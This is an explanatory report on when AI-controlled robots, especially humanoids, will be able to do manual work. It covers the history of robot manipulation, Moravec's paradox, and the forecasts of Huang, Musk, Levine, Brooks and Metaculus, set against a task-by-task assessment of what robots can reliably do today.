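# When will AI work through robots? Forecasts, data and hardware needs, and why experts disagree

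## What embodied AI is and why manual work is hard to automate

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a body, usually a robot. Companies often call it "physical AI". The Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* (2026) uses that term more broadly, to include software that monitors a city's traffic and retimes the signals, but for robots that do manual work the two terms cover the same machines. Much of the current interest is in humanoids, which are robots with a roughly human form, usually two arms and either legs or a wheeled base. Their makers hope that one such machine could do jobs designed for people without the workplace having to be rebuilt.

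People in the field disagree about when that will happen, and by a lot. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, wrote in 2025 that many expect it in as little as two years, and that to expect it "any time within decades" is "pure fantasy thinking". (Brooks's own company builds wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a stake in the answer.)

VerWey (2026), in a policy primer also titled *Physical AI*, lists five hardware systems in a robot: a structure, actuators (the motors and gearing that move the joints), a power supply, computers and sensors. The hard part is contact with objects. In the Shanghai monograph's example, an AI system may correctly explain how to pick up a glass but still be unable to estimate its weight, find a stable grip, detect that it has begun to slip, or press harder in time.

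### Scripted, remotely operated and learned behaviour

On video, three quite different machines can look the same.

A scripted robot repeats movements that a programmer fixed in advance. The first one on an assembly line, a Unimate, began unloading a die-casting press at a General Motors plant in Trenton, New Jersey, in 1961, according to The Henry Ford's *Robot, First Unimate Robot Ever Installed on an Assembly Line, 1961*. It carried out commands stored on a magnetic drum one step at a time, according to Assembly Magazine. Such robots are fast and accurate as long as nothing is out of place. MIT Technology Review's *This Robot Could Transform Manufacturing* (2012) describes a small plastics firm that had 24 of them. Each took up to a day to program, and if a part was out of line, the arm would keep grabbing at empty air.

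In teleoperation, a person steers the robot remotely, often with a headset and hand controllers. At a Tesla event in October 2024, guests chatted with the company's Optimus humanoids. According to Bloomberg's *Tesla's Optimus robots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024), employees elsewhere oversaw many of those interactions, while AI controlled the walking. Tesla had not advertised the human help, though the voice coming from at least one robot admitted to it, according to a later account in Fortune (2025).

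The third kind of robot acts on a learned policy. A policy is the function, usually a neural network, that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. The robot learns these movements in training, so no programmer has to specify them. The roboticist Christian Hubicki, interviewed for *Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* (2024), also sorts robot control into pre-programmed, teleoperated and autonomous.

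Products can combine autonomy with human guidance. NEO, a $20,000 home humanoid from the company 1X, is supposed to do chores on its own, but owners can book a company expert to guide it through an unfamiliar chore, according to 1X's *NEO Home Robot* page. Merritt (2026) wrote in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that NEO "still needs help".

A teleoperated demonstration is evidence that a robot's hardware can do a task, but not that the robot can do it on its own. If a person can fold laundry through a robot's arms, then the arms and grippers are good enough for laundry, and the robot lacks only the policy, the software that would control them without a person. Anyone forecasting when capable robots will arrive needs to know whether a video demonstrates the hardware or the policy.

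### How a robot folds a shirt

Folding a shirt is an example of manipulation, which means using grippers or hands to move or change objects. In *ALOE* (2026), a two-armed robot takes a T-shirt out of a small basket, spreads it flat and folds it. The robot's control policy receives three camera images, one from the head and one from each wrist, along with 32 readings of the robot's own state, such as its joint positions. From these it computes 50 movement commands of 14 numbers each. The robot carries out only the first five. By then the cloth has shifted, so the policy takes in new images and computes another 50 commands. This repeats until the shirt is folded or the attempt exceeds 10,000 steps.

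Brooks quotes a colleague, Benjie Holson, who points out that a wooden block can lie on one of six sides, but a towel can bunch up in countless ways, and no programmer can write a movement for each. So researchers mostly use imitation learning, in which a policy learns to reproduce recorded demonstrations. Teleoperation's second use is to collect these demonstrations. A person steers the robot through the task repeatedly while a computer records the images and movements. The *ALOE* robot started from 150 demonstrations. For the robot tasks in *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026), which include shirt folding, operators recorded 545 demonstrations, totaling 5.7 hours.

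In that second experiment, the gripper often closed beside the fabric or caught the wrong edge, which is a failure of sensing. At other times the robot repeated a step it had already finished, apparently because the policy could not tell from the shirt's shape how far along it was. One mistake also disrupts the folds that follow, because each depends on the earlier ones having left the shirt in the right shape. *FoldBack* (Zhuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each grasp, backs up after a miss and tries again at a different spot. In tests on 33 real garments, it succeeded 75.2% of the time, against 45.7% for the best earlier method. That is a large gain, but about one attempt in four still failed at a chore most people find easy.

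Transfer means succeeding with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data, and most of the argument about dates depends on it. *WARP-RM* (2026) tested its folding policies on T-shirts that had not appeared in training, each pulled crumpled from a bin. *Elucidating the Design Space* also changed the prints on the shirts, the tablecloth and the clutter around it. These are fair tests of transfer from one T-shirt to another, but a household would want much more. For example, one of Holson's proposed challenges is to hang up a men's dress shirt that starts with a sleeve inside out, and to fasten at least one button.

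T-shirts are also easy to handle. Holson points out that folding them takes little wrist force and no finger control beyond opening and closing, that a camera can check the grip without any sense of touch, and that precision of one to three centimetres is enough. Hardly any of this is true of fastening a button, so folding T-shirts is weaker evidence of general manual ability than it seems.

### Moravec's paradox

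Computers have been able to play chess at grandmaster level but not to button a shirt, which a child can do. This pattern is known as Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that it is "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance on intelligence tests" but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and mobility.

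*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes the experience behind the remark. By 1965, programs could prove theorems and solve calculus problems about as well as college freshmen. But when laboratories at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and arms to their computers, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Two decades later, Carnegie Mellon had machines that ranked among the world's top 100 chess players, but a person had to type in the moves, and a robot that could reliably pick up the pieces was still out of reach.

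Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving to survive for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become very efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People find it hard because they have not evolved to do it well, and they overlook how difficult walking and grasping are because everyone can do them. Moravec also compared the retina's circuits with computer-vision programs and estimated that matching one retina would take a billion computations per second, and matching a whole brain would take ten trillion.

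Moravec thought that a first generation of general-purpose robots would need about a billion operations per second. Computers have since met that requirement, at least for the simpler robots, and VerWey reports that off-the-shelf electronics now offer more than enough computing power for most current robots. Faster computers did not automatically produce dexterous robots, so a shortage of computing power cannot have been the whole problem.

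Moravec's paradox may be an unreliable guide to the future. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested it. A test would compare how hard a broad sample of tasks is for people and for machines. But researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of a picture, or that seem hopeless for both, such as predicting stock prices. Without those tasks, the sample will appear to support the paradox even if it is false. *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* adds that the popular version, in which whatever is hard for people is easy for computers and vice versa, goes well beyond Moravec's original point about the amount of computation that perception and movement require.

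Narayanan's best evidence is computer vision, which was a standard example of the paradox until object recognition improved dramatically around 2012 and people stopped citing it. Moravec's paradox is an observation about what has been easy for AI so far, not a law. It explains why chess programs arrived before robot housekeepers, but it doesn't show when robot housekeepers will arrive, and it can't rule out that manipulation will improve as vision did.

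### From Ernst's hand to Baxter

Researchers have been trying to control mechanical hands by computer for as long as factories have used robots. In 1961, the year the first Unimate started work in Trenton, Heinrich Ernst finished a doctoral thesis at MIT, *MH-1, a computer-operated mechanical hand*. The hand picked up blocks and stacked them. Unlike the Unimate, it was meant to be given a goal and have the computer perceive the scene and work out what to do, as Ernst explained in a paper the following year. Engineers developed the parallel-jaw gripper, two fingers that open and close together, in the mid-1960s, and Brooks notes that it is still the dominant robot hand.

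Researchers at Waseda University in Tokyo completed WABOT-1, the first full-scale humanoid robot, in 1973. It walked, held simple conversations in Japanese, and gripped and carried objects with hands that had touch sensors. According to Waseda University's *WABOT* page, its makers credited it with the mental faculty of a one-and-a-half-year-old child. They may have overrated it, since Moravec put American robots of the same years well below a six-month-old.

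Honda worked on legs first. Its E0 robot of 1986 took 15 seconds per step, according to Honda's *History of Robotics Development*. Ten years later, the 210-kilogram P2 could climb stairs and push carts without a cable. The smaller, lighter ASIMO followed in 2000, and by 2011 it could run at 9 kilometres per hour, hop on one leg, and open a bottle and pour water into a paper cup. Pouring was difficult because the hand holding the cup had to tighten its grip as the cup got heavier, without crushing the paper. ASIMO did this using sensors in its fingertips.

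ASIMO never became a household helper, and Honda ended its development in 2022 (Ingram, 2022, *Do androids dream of early retirement?*). Takahide Yoshiike, who worked on its legs, gives part of the reason in Honda's *P2, the origin of ASIMO, recognized globally as a milestone* (2026). ASIMO could regain its balance after bumping into someone, but Honda could not guarantee that it would never fall, perhaps onto a small child. The company now develops hands and legs separately and has turned to "avatar" robots, which a person operates remotely with some help from AI.

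Baxter was a commercial attempt at the problem. Brooks founded Rethink Robotics in 2008 and released this two-armed factory robot in 2012 for $22,000. A worker could teach it a job in minutes by moving its arms, it could recognise a part that had toppled over, and it was gentle enough to work without a safety cage. Its first job at the plastics firm was still only to move parts from a conveyor to a table. Rethink sold thousands of Baxters and of a second model, Sawyer, but closed in October 2018. Baxter was cheap, safe and easy to teach, but that did not make it a general worker.

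### Why hopes rose again after 2022

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 changed what people thought learning from data could do. Brooks, though a sceptic, fairly describes the case for applying it to robot hands. Speech recognition had improved sharply once engineers dropped their hand-made models of speech sounds and let a network learn from recordings. Image recognition improved in the same way after researchers stopped hand-coding features such as lines and shading. Language models then learned to write fluently from text alone. Decades of mathematical work on robot hands had produced nothing close to human dexterity, so it seemed worth collecting a great deal of data on hands at work and training a network on that.

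The analogy is imperfect. Brooks objects that the engineers behind the earlier successes had first worked out how to prepare the signal, drawing on decades of telephone research in the case of speech. Robots also have much less data to learn from. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) compares the trillions of tokens, or word fragments, used to train a language model with robot datasets of at most a million or so episodes, each the record of one task. The comparison is rough because the units differ, but robot data is scarce. However, models pretrained on images and text have proved to be useful starting points for robot policies, so a robot doesn't have to learn from scratch what a shirt looks like.

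Robot bodies have also improved. In 1991 Moravec complained that lead-acid batteries made up about a third of a mobile robot's weight and that its motors needed gears as heavy as the motors themselves. VerWey writes that electric motors now deliver more power for their weight, sensors are better and cheaper, and batteries hold enough energy for their weight to make longer working times practical.

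### What an arrival date depends on

According to VerWey, attempts to build helpful robots have repeatedly failed because hardware and software matured at different times. A forecast therefore has to cover both. Learning methods must produce policies that recover from their own mistakes and work on much more than T-shirts, and someone has to collect the data to train them. Robot hands must handle buttons as well as towels. A robot's body must carry enough power to work for a useful length of time. It must also be safe when it falls, which Honda could not promise after two decades with ASIMO.

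One of these can partly make up for another. A hand that senses more may work with a simpler policy, and stronger general AI might learn from less data. Limits on production are harder to compensate for. VerWey cites financial analysts who found that touch sensors, certain force sensors and the precision screws that drive some joints are not yet ready for mass production.

Investors' beliefs about when AI will work through robots help determine how much money is available to develop them. VerWey describes a loop in which better AI improves the robots, better prospects attract investment, and investment pays for hardware that gathers more data for the AI. The loop can break before robots become profitable. Rethink Robotics, for example, had raised $149.5 million by the time it shut down (Crowe 2018, *Inside the Rethink Robotics shutdown*).

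## What the forecasts predict and how earlier ones turned out

In March 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, called humanoid robots "a few-years-away problem". That September Brooks wrote that humanoids with even minimal dexterity were "more than ten years away" from making anyone a profit. *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World*, in Scientific American, quotes both remarks to show how widely experts disagree. Part of the gap comes from the events they had in mind. Huang was talking about humanoids "wandering around", probably in factories first (Nellis 2025, *Nvidia CEO*), while Brooks was talking about humanoids that make money. Both forecasts could come true if companies put thousands of humanoids in factories at a loss.

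A lot of the argument about dates is like this. Forecasts about robots refer to at least five different events, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest:

1. A demonstration, in which a robot does a task in a laboratory or on video.
2. A paid pilot, in which a customer pays to try a few robots, usually with the maker's engineers close by.
3. Profitable use, in which the robots earn more than they cost.
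4. An autonomous household robot, which does the chores in an ordinary home without a remote operator.
5. Replacement of most manual labour.

Getting to one of these doesn't guarantee the next. Honda's ASIMO never got from demonstrations to housework, and Rethink closed despite its paying customers.

### Who predicted what

At the CES trade show in January 2026, Huang made a bolder forecast than the one about factories. Asked how long humanoid robots would need to reach human-level ability, Huang answered "This year", according to TechSpot (2026). But in the same answer, Huang said that fine motor skills are "extremely hard", that a hand is hard to build, and that robots have eyes but still need touch. Huang expected walking to improve first, then large movements and grasping, and fine dexterity last. A robot without touch or fine dexterity can't match people at most manual jobs, so Huang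 either meant something much narrower than the question or wasn't giving a serious date.

Huang has also predicted a "ChatGPT moment" for robotics. In January 2025 he said it was around the corner, and a year later he said it was "nearly here", as Goldman (2026) pointed out in *A year ago, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the 'ChatGPT moment' for robotics*. This forecast is hard to score because nobody has said what would count. If it means a robot that the general public can try, it hadn't happened by September 2026, when Newman (2026) wrote in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that no robot equivalent of ChatGPT was available even to most people in AI.

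In his current forecast, made in January 2026, Elon Musk suggested that Tesla's Optimus humanoid would probably go on sale by the end of 2027. A few weeks later he announced that Tesla would stop making two of its car models and use their factory space in Fremont, California, to build humanoids, according to *The Humanoid Robot Delusion* (Dotan, 2026). He has mentioned a price as low as $20,000. A sales date is easy to check, but it is weak evidence of what the robot can do. For example, 1X's NEO has the same price but still needs a remote operator for most tasks, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's October 2026 article *AI breakthroughs in robotics won't change your life any time soon*.

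*Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives 2030 as Sergey Levine's median estimate for when a robot will be able to run a household autonomously. Levine is a professor at Berkeley and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, which develops general-purpose models for controlling robots. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he described the eventual product as a robot that would run the household for six months or a year after its owner told it once that dinner is at six and laundry is on Saturdays.

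The transcript shows that this estimate is less firm than it looks. Patel first asked for the years at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Levine didn't give any, and instead talked about when robots would first be useful enough to go out into the world and start learning from their own work, which Levine hoped was one or two years off. Patel then announced a "binary search" for a year and narrowed the range to between five and ten, and Levine replied, "I think five is a good median". A moment earlier, Levine had called a single-digit number of years reasonable if researchers are "a bit lucky and everything kind of goes as planned". But a median should leave half of the probability for later dates, so an estimate that assumes some luck is closer to a good case than to a median.

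Patel also suggested that a robot able to run a house could do most blue-collar work, which would mean robots could do that work in 2030 too. Levine didn't accept this and said the robots would start with a narrow range of tasks and work alongside people. When Patel pressed for the share of all physical labour that robots would do, Levine declined to give one.

Brooks's second prediction, which covers the decade to the end of 2035, is that "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036" (Brooks, 2026, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*). Brooks adds that dexterity may improve markedly in that time, because today's deployed robots are far below even "pathetic". Robot hands could therefore get much better, and become useful in many jobs, without proving Brooks wrong.

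Some of the best-known sceptics give no date. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said at Davos in January 2026 that no company building humanoids has any idea how to make them smart enough to be useful, according to *Media Monitor*. The roboticist Ken Goldberg doubts that online videos of people can supply the missing data, because the videos don't reveal the detailed motions. If these criticisms of current methods are right, forecasts that extrapolate from those methods have no basis, but a better method could appear next year or in 2050.

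Forecasts in China vary just as widely. Experts at the Boao Forum, an annual conference, said in March 2026 that humanoids would take two to ten years to reach the market at scale, according to Caixin Global's *Bringing Humanoid Robots to Market Could Be Anywhere From Two Years* (2026). The individual forecasts, which come from the AI-generated digest accompanying the article, also seem to be about different milestones, so averaging them would be a mistake. Wang Xiaogang, who chairs ACE Robotics, expected a "tipping point" by 2027. Chen Jianyu, the founder of the humanoid maker Robot Era, thought commercial viability was five to ten years away. Shao Hao, chief scientist of the phone maker Vivo's robotics lab, expected the big breakthrough in ten years.

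| Who | When stated | Event | Date | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang | January 2026 | Human-level ability | 2026 | Nvidia sells chips for training and running robots |
| Sergey Levine | 2025 | A robot doing one useful job for real customers | 2026 or 2027 (a hope) | Co-founded Physical Intelligence |
| Wang Xiaogang | March 2026 | "Tipping point" for humanoids | By 2027 | Chairs ACE Robotics |
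| Elon Musk | January 2026 | Optimus on sale to the public | End of 2027 | Tesla is converting car production to robots |
| Jensen Huang | March 2025 | Humanoids "wandering around", factories first | Before 2030 | As above |
| Sergey Levine | 2025 | Robots running a household alone | 2030 (median) | As above |
| Chen Jianyu | March 2026 | Commercially viable humanoids | 2031 to 2036 | Founded Robot Era |
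| Shao Hao | March 2026 | Major breakthrough | 2036 | Works for Vivo, which has a robotics lab |
| Jonathan Hurst | October 2026 | Useful work in homes | About 2036 | Works at Agility Robotics, which makes warehouse humanoids |
| Rodney Brooks | September 2025 | First profitable humanoids, even with minimal dexterity | After September 2035 | Company builds wheeled warehouse robots |
| Rodney Brooks | January 2026 | Deployed dexterity no longer "pathetic" beside human hands | After 2036 | As above |
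| Yann LeCun | January 2026 | Humanoids smart enough to be useful | None given | Argues that methods that worked for language don't work for robots |
| Ken Goldberg | August 2025 | None; doubts that videos can supply the data | None given | Academic roboticist |

### Where the forecasts really conflict

Many of the forecasts in the table could come true together. Tesla could start selling Optimus in 2027, and by then a robot running Physical Intelligence's software could be folding boxes for a satisfied customer. Brooks could still be right, because Optimus might lose money and the box-folding robot might not be a humanoid.

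But the forecasts about profitable humanoids conflict under any definition. Huang thought in 2025 that the value of a factory humanoid would be "very, very easy to determine", guessed that one would rent for $100,000, and called that "pretty good economics". Chen, whose company makes humanoids, doesn't expect them to be commercially viable before 2031. Brooks expects no profitable ones before late 2035. This is probably the most useful disagreement to watch, because company accounts, rather than videos, will settle it fairly soon.

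Forecasters disagree even more about homes. Cathie Wood, head of the investment firm ARK, has said that humanoids will "transform" home life by 2028, although ARK itself estimates that a humanoid is 200,000 times more complex than a robotaxi, according to Prof G Media's *Why Tech Is Irrationally Obsessed With Humanoid Robots*. Levine's date of 2030 is only a little later, but Hurst thinks useful work in homes will take ten years. Marc Theermann, chief strategy officer at Boston Dynamics, which makes the Atlas humanoid, wasn't sure that the company even believes in humanoids in the home "in the foreseeable future", according to Longreads' *Kicking Robots* (2025).

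No one in the table predicts when robots will replace most manual labour, but many people seem to believe it will happen soon. Newman describes a widespread view in San Francisco's AI scene that humanoids will soon take over all physical labour, including building more humanoids. Investors have asked Brooks why anyone would bother with wheeled robots when everyone knows that humanoids will take over most human jobs in two years. Because these predictions aren't attributed to anyone in particular, it is hard to hold anyone accountable for them.

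Financial stakes explain some of these differences. Nvidia's chips go into other companies' robots, Tesla has given up car production for Optimus, and Wood manages $15 billion of investments, so all three benefit when people expect robots soon. But several of the long forecasts also come from people who build humanoids. Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs the start-up Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer of the 1990s. He meant that the idea is right but the technology isn't ready. Brooks quotes this from a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report in which several founders tried to lower expectations. Hurst's doubts about robots in homes do little harm to Agility's business, since its robots work in warehouses. Chen's forecast is better evidence because it goes against his company's interest: it is about the market that Robot Era depends on.

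### What groups of forecasters expect

Group forecasts have two advantages over interviews, in that the question has a fixed wording and most of the people answering have nothing to sell. In April 2026, Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions, launched a series of robotics questions with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

In Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, the estimate for robots doing this on their own is August 2030. On another question, the estimate for when general-purpose robots will be able to build a small house on their own is August 2032, according to a Metaculus listing from early December 2026. The two-year gap is surprisingly short, because building a house involves heavy lifting, wiring, plumbing and outdoor work, while a teenager can build a computer at a desk. Both questions are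 about when robots will "be able to" do the work, so a single convincing demonstration might be enough for the house, and it could come years before any builder found the robots worth buying.

The forecasts also come from very few people, 19 for the computer question and 16 for the house question. With only 16 forecasters, a few enthusiasts can move the estimate by years. By contrast, 108 people on the same site predicted how much Americans would spend online on Cyber Monday. Their estimate of $15.3 billion was close to the actual $15.6 billion, but they had many earlier Cyber Mondays to go by.

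Small changes in a question's wording also affect the forecasts. One Metaculus question is whether a commercially available general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video will cost less than $20,000 before 2030. Metaculus put the chance at 45% in October 2025, according to a copy of its *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), and at 74% by July 2026. Traders on a play-money prediction market bet on a harder question, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed before January 1st, 2030?* They put the chance at 67% in January 2025 and 49% in December, when the question had about a year less to run.

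Confidence in a cheap robot that learns rose, while confidence in a reliable one fell. These changes happened on different sites and mostly at different times, so they may not reflect a single shift in opinion, but they are consistent with each other. Prices have fallen quickly, and some humanoids already cost less than $20,000. Reliability is much harder to judge from outside, and the traders had just seen a year pass without a robot that met their standard.

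A third kind of question is how many robots people will buy. In October 2025, 23 Metaculus forecasters expected buyers worldwide to have bought a total of 3.47 million humanoids for domestic tasks before 2031. Makers shipped roughly 15,000 humanoids of every kind in 2025, according to *Media Monitor*. For the total to reach 3.47 million in the next five years, shipments would have to grow about 2.7-fold every year, even if every one of those robots went to a home. Yet the estimate is cautious by the industry's standards. Brooks mentions the chief executive of a humanoid company who predicted that 10% of US households would have humanoids by 2030. That would be about 13 million robots, nearly four times the Metaculus estimate for the whole world.

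Forecasters are more confident about investment in robotics than about robots doing chores. They put an 80% chance on some organisation or state launching a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031, and they expect four or five robotics companies to be worth more than $100 billion before 2032. Neither outcome would show that the robots work well, because investors can fund factories and bid up shares years before anyone knows how good the machines are.

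### How a bank gets to a billion robots

Morgan Stanley projects nearly one billion humanoids by 2050, in a market worth more than $5 trillion, according to *Media Monitor*. Forecasters usually make long-range market projections by multiplying up from the size of the labour market, so they can produce an estimate even though experts disagree about whether a humanoid will turn a profit by 2035.

As a made-up example, suppose that two billion people do manual work, robots become able to do half of their jobs, employers automate half of those, and one robot replaces one person. That would take 500 million robots. Doubling either share doubles the total, so it would be a billion if robots could do all of the jobs. The number of workers is reasonably well known, but the other inputs are guesses about questions that roboticists disagree on.

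The year comes from a further assumption about how fast buyers will adopt the robots once they work. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) is explicit about this kind of assumption. It supposes that robots make a large leap in capability in the next few years and become able to do most manual tasks, which would make demand nearly unlimited, and then examines how quickly factories could respond. Because the study assumes the leap, its results aren't evidence that the leap will happen. Similarly, a bank's projection shows how large the market could be if robots can do the work, and it shouldn't count as another expert opinion on whether or when they will be able to.

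If a humanoid lasts ten years, maintaining the projected billion would take 100 million replacements a year. Shipments would have to grow by about 42% a year for 25 years to get from 15,000 in 2025 to 100 million in 2050. As an example of exceptionally fast growth in a complex technology, Brooks chose launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which grew by 38% a year for eight years. The projection requires faster growth than that for about three times as long, though this doesn't prove it wrong, since robots are easier to mass-produce than rocket launches.

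The price and revenue estimates are so far apart that the forecasters can't all have been estimating the same thing with the same care. If Morgan Stanley's $5 trillion is yearly revenue, it comes to about $5,000 per robot, a twentieth of what Huang guessed a humanoid would rent for. Musk has said that Optimus alone could generate $30 trillion in revenue, six times Morgan Stanley's figure for the entire market.

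### How earlier predictions turned out

Tesla's dates have slipped. In 2024 Musk said that Tesla would be using Optimus in its own car factories by 2025 and producing it for other companies by 2026. Neither has really happened. According to Prof G Media, no humanoids are doing meaningful work in Tesla's factories and Tesla has delivered none. Musk said in January 2026 that some Optimus robots were doing simple tasks there, so on a generous reading the first prediction might be partly right. The new date for public sales is the end of 2027. At the start of 2026 that was about two years away, roughly the same wait that Musk had predicted for outside customers in 2024, so the new date will probably slip too.

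Huang predicted human-level ability in 2026. Less than a month of the year remains, and the prediction has failed by any ordinary reading. Rivière and Denain, who assessed robots task by task for Epoch AI, found that robots which navigate, such as food-delivery robots, are in commercial use, but that most industrial and household tasks are still beyond commercial deployment. In October 2026 Agility's humanoids were still doing only simple jobs such as moving bins, according to *Media Monitor*. Huang's earlier and more modest forecast, about humanoids in factories, runs until 2030 and could still come true. His reason for it was that factory jobs are well defined and the surroundings are controlled.

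Brooks is unusual in keeping score in public. On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. The January 2026 review concludes that they "held up pretty well", though they were a little too optimistic overall. In July 2026 Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, marked two of the robotics predictions as correct 18 months early:

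| Brooks's 2018 prediction | Date given | Brooks's verdict in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | Not before 2028 | Correct; no solid demonstration of even one such task |
| Robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | Deployed not before 2028 | Correct; no plausible demonstration |
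| Robot that can get around almost any US home | Laboratory demonstration not before 2026, expensive product not before 2030, affordable product not before 2035 | Product dates "in real danger" of being too optimistic |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | Not before 2030, and by 2040 "(I hope!)" | Still open |

This is a better record than Tesla's or Huang's, but it is also easier to achieve. Most of the robotics predictions have the form "not before" a certain year, so they can fail only if something arrives early. If the robot comes 30 years late, or never, the prediction still counts as correct. Brooks admits this about Mars, where he expects to mark two predictions "not wrong" even though they now look wildly optimistic. The product dates for the home robot can't be proved wrong by a delay either, but the expectation that such robots would arrive soon after those dates may still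 prove wrong.

The predictions that also have a latest date are the best tests of Brooks's forecasting. Brooks correctly predicted that a widely accepted "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, but did not foresee that it would be large language models. Brooks was too optimistic in predicting more than one suborbital tourist flight a week by 2026, and expects to have been too optimistic in predicting that cities would close areas to human drivers by 2031. Brooks also failed to foresee how quickly Falcon 9 launches would multiply. That error should worry sceptics about robots more, because it shows that a hard physical technology can sometimes grow faster than an experienced engineer expects.

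The scorecard is good evidence that new machines usually take longer to reach ordinary use than their makers hope. It is weaker evidence for Brooks's claim about dexterity after 2036, because no prediction about robot hands has come due yet. Brooks also seems, from the scorecard, to have become more pessimistic. In 2018 Brooks hoped to see dexterous hands generally available by 2040, but by 2025 he was calling it fantasy to expect humanoids to step into human jobs "any time within decades". The two statements can both be right, because stepping into human jobs is a much bigger achievement than having dexterous hands.

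Another difficulty is that Brooks both makes the forecasts and judges them. Brooks has added a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like the thing predicted but depend on people behind the scenes. The main example is Waymo's taxis, which have no driver but get advice from remote staff when they are stuck. Brooks doesn't think this is what companies promised, and wants credit for having said that the real thing would take longer. That is fair, and Brooks has also counted Waymo-style services towards a forecast about driverless taxis in 50 cities, even though this made the forecast easier to prove wrong. But a less sceptical judge could decide that the same taxis show driverless cars have arrived.

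Robots will probably cause the same argument. Brooks expects people to start using the word "humanoid" for machines with wheels, a single arm or simple two-fingered grippers, and he expects there to be plenty of them in 15 years. If a wheeled robot with grippers is profitable in warehouses by 2032, with someone in an office helping it twice an hour, its maker will say that profitable humanoids have arrived early, and Brooks will be able to dispute that. To prevent the argument, a forecast would have to specify the task, the place, how often the robot may fail and how much human help it may have. None of the forecasts in the first table specifies all four.

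## What robots can do reliably today

Robots already do some physical work for paying customers without anyone steering them. Mostly they move themselves around, or move simple objects in places engineers have arranged to suit the robots. Nearly all the housework and assembly in the forecasts is still at the laboratory stage.

Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, rated the best available robots on 14 specific tasks for Epoch AI. They chose tasks that matter economically, that call for skills useful in other jobs, and that had left enough evidence to judge. They ignored scripted and teleoperated robots, which rules out most of the robots now in factories, but accepted any body shape. For each task they looked at how often the robot succeeded, how its speed compared with a person's, what it cost, and whether it could cope with new objects and places. They then assigned one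 of five levels:

1. Early research: robots have done only fragments of the task, and the core skills remain unproven even in controlled settings.
2. Significant limits in the lab: robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
3. Validated in the lab: robots have shown most of the required skills, with reasonable reliability, in controlled settings.
4. Pilot deployment: robots do the task in the real world, but only in a limited area or a limited way.
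5. Production deployment: robots do the task commercially, meet the field's safety and quality standards, and have proved worth the money.

| Task | Level, February 2026 | What the best robots had done |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | Positioned one type of plank while a person did all the screwing |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | Grilled meat, made a sandwich or an omelette; no pasta dish or salad |
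| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits | Plugged cables into ports that are easy to reach |
| Insert small objects, such as keys | Significant limits | Opened a lock with a key, about five times slower than a person |
| Water plants | Significant limits | Poured water, some of it onto the leaves and the floor |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits | Loaded a dishwasher or wiped counters; no robot did the whole job |
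| Take out the trash | Significant limits | Carried a bag out of a building; no robot took it from the bin or closed it |
| Sort packages on a conveyor | Validated in the lab | About 95% success over an hour, four times slower than a person |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in the lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in the lab | Put things away and made beds in unfamiliar homes, often not at the first try |
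| Transport a person inside a building | Pilot | Carried airport passengers between floors in a wheelchair |
| Deliver food | Pilot | Made paid deliveries by wheeled robot and drone in small zones |
| Pick and place varied items | Production | Over 99% success in warehouses |
| Navigate underwater | Production | Inspected seabeds and pipes commercially |

Ten of the 14 tasks had not left the laboratory. Of the 11 that involve handling objects, only warehouse picking had.

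The list probably overstates what robots can do, because it includes only tasks that robots have been shown doing a fair number of times, and people don't publish videos of robots failing at tasks such as rewiring a house. But some of the definitions are strict. The cooking robot, for example, has to learn a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations, even though a robot that could make only three dishes might be useful.

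### From warehouse picking to household skills

Robots' strongest results in handling objects are in warehouses. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robotic arm, takes items from storage pods and stows them, adjusting its grip for objects ranging from a book to a bag of Skittles. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot, unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do. Roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed estimated that such systems are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%.

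If an arm handles 300 items an hour (a made-up but plausible rate), it fails three times an hour at a 99% success rate and about once every three hours at 99.9%. One person could look after ten times as many arms at the higher rate. Both robots also rely heavily on their surroundings and on people. Vulcan works in a zone without people and can hardly move from its spot, and a person steps in when it can't handle an item. An employee has to bring Stretch to the right container.

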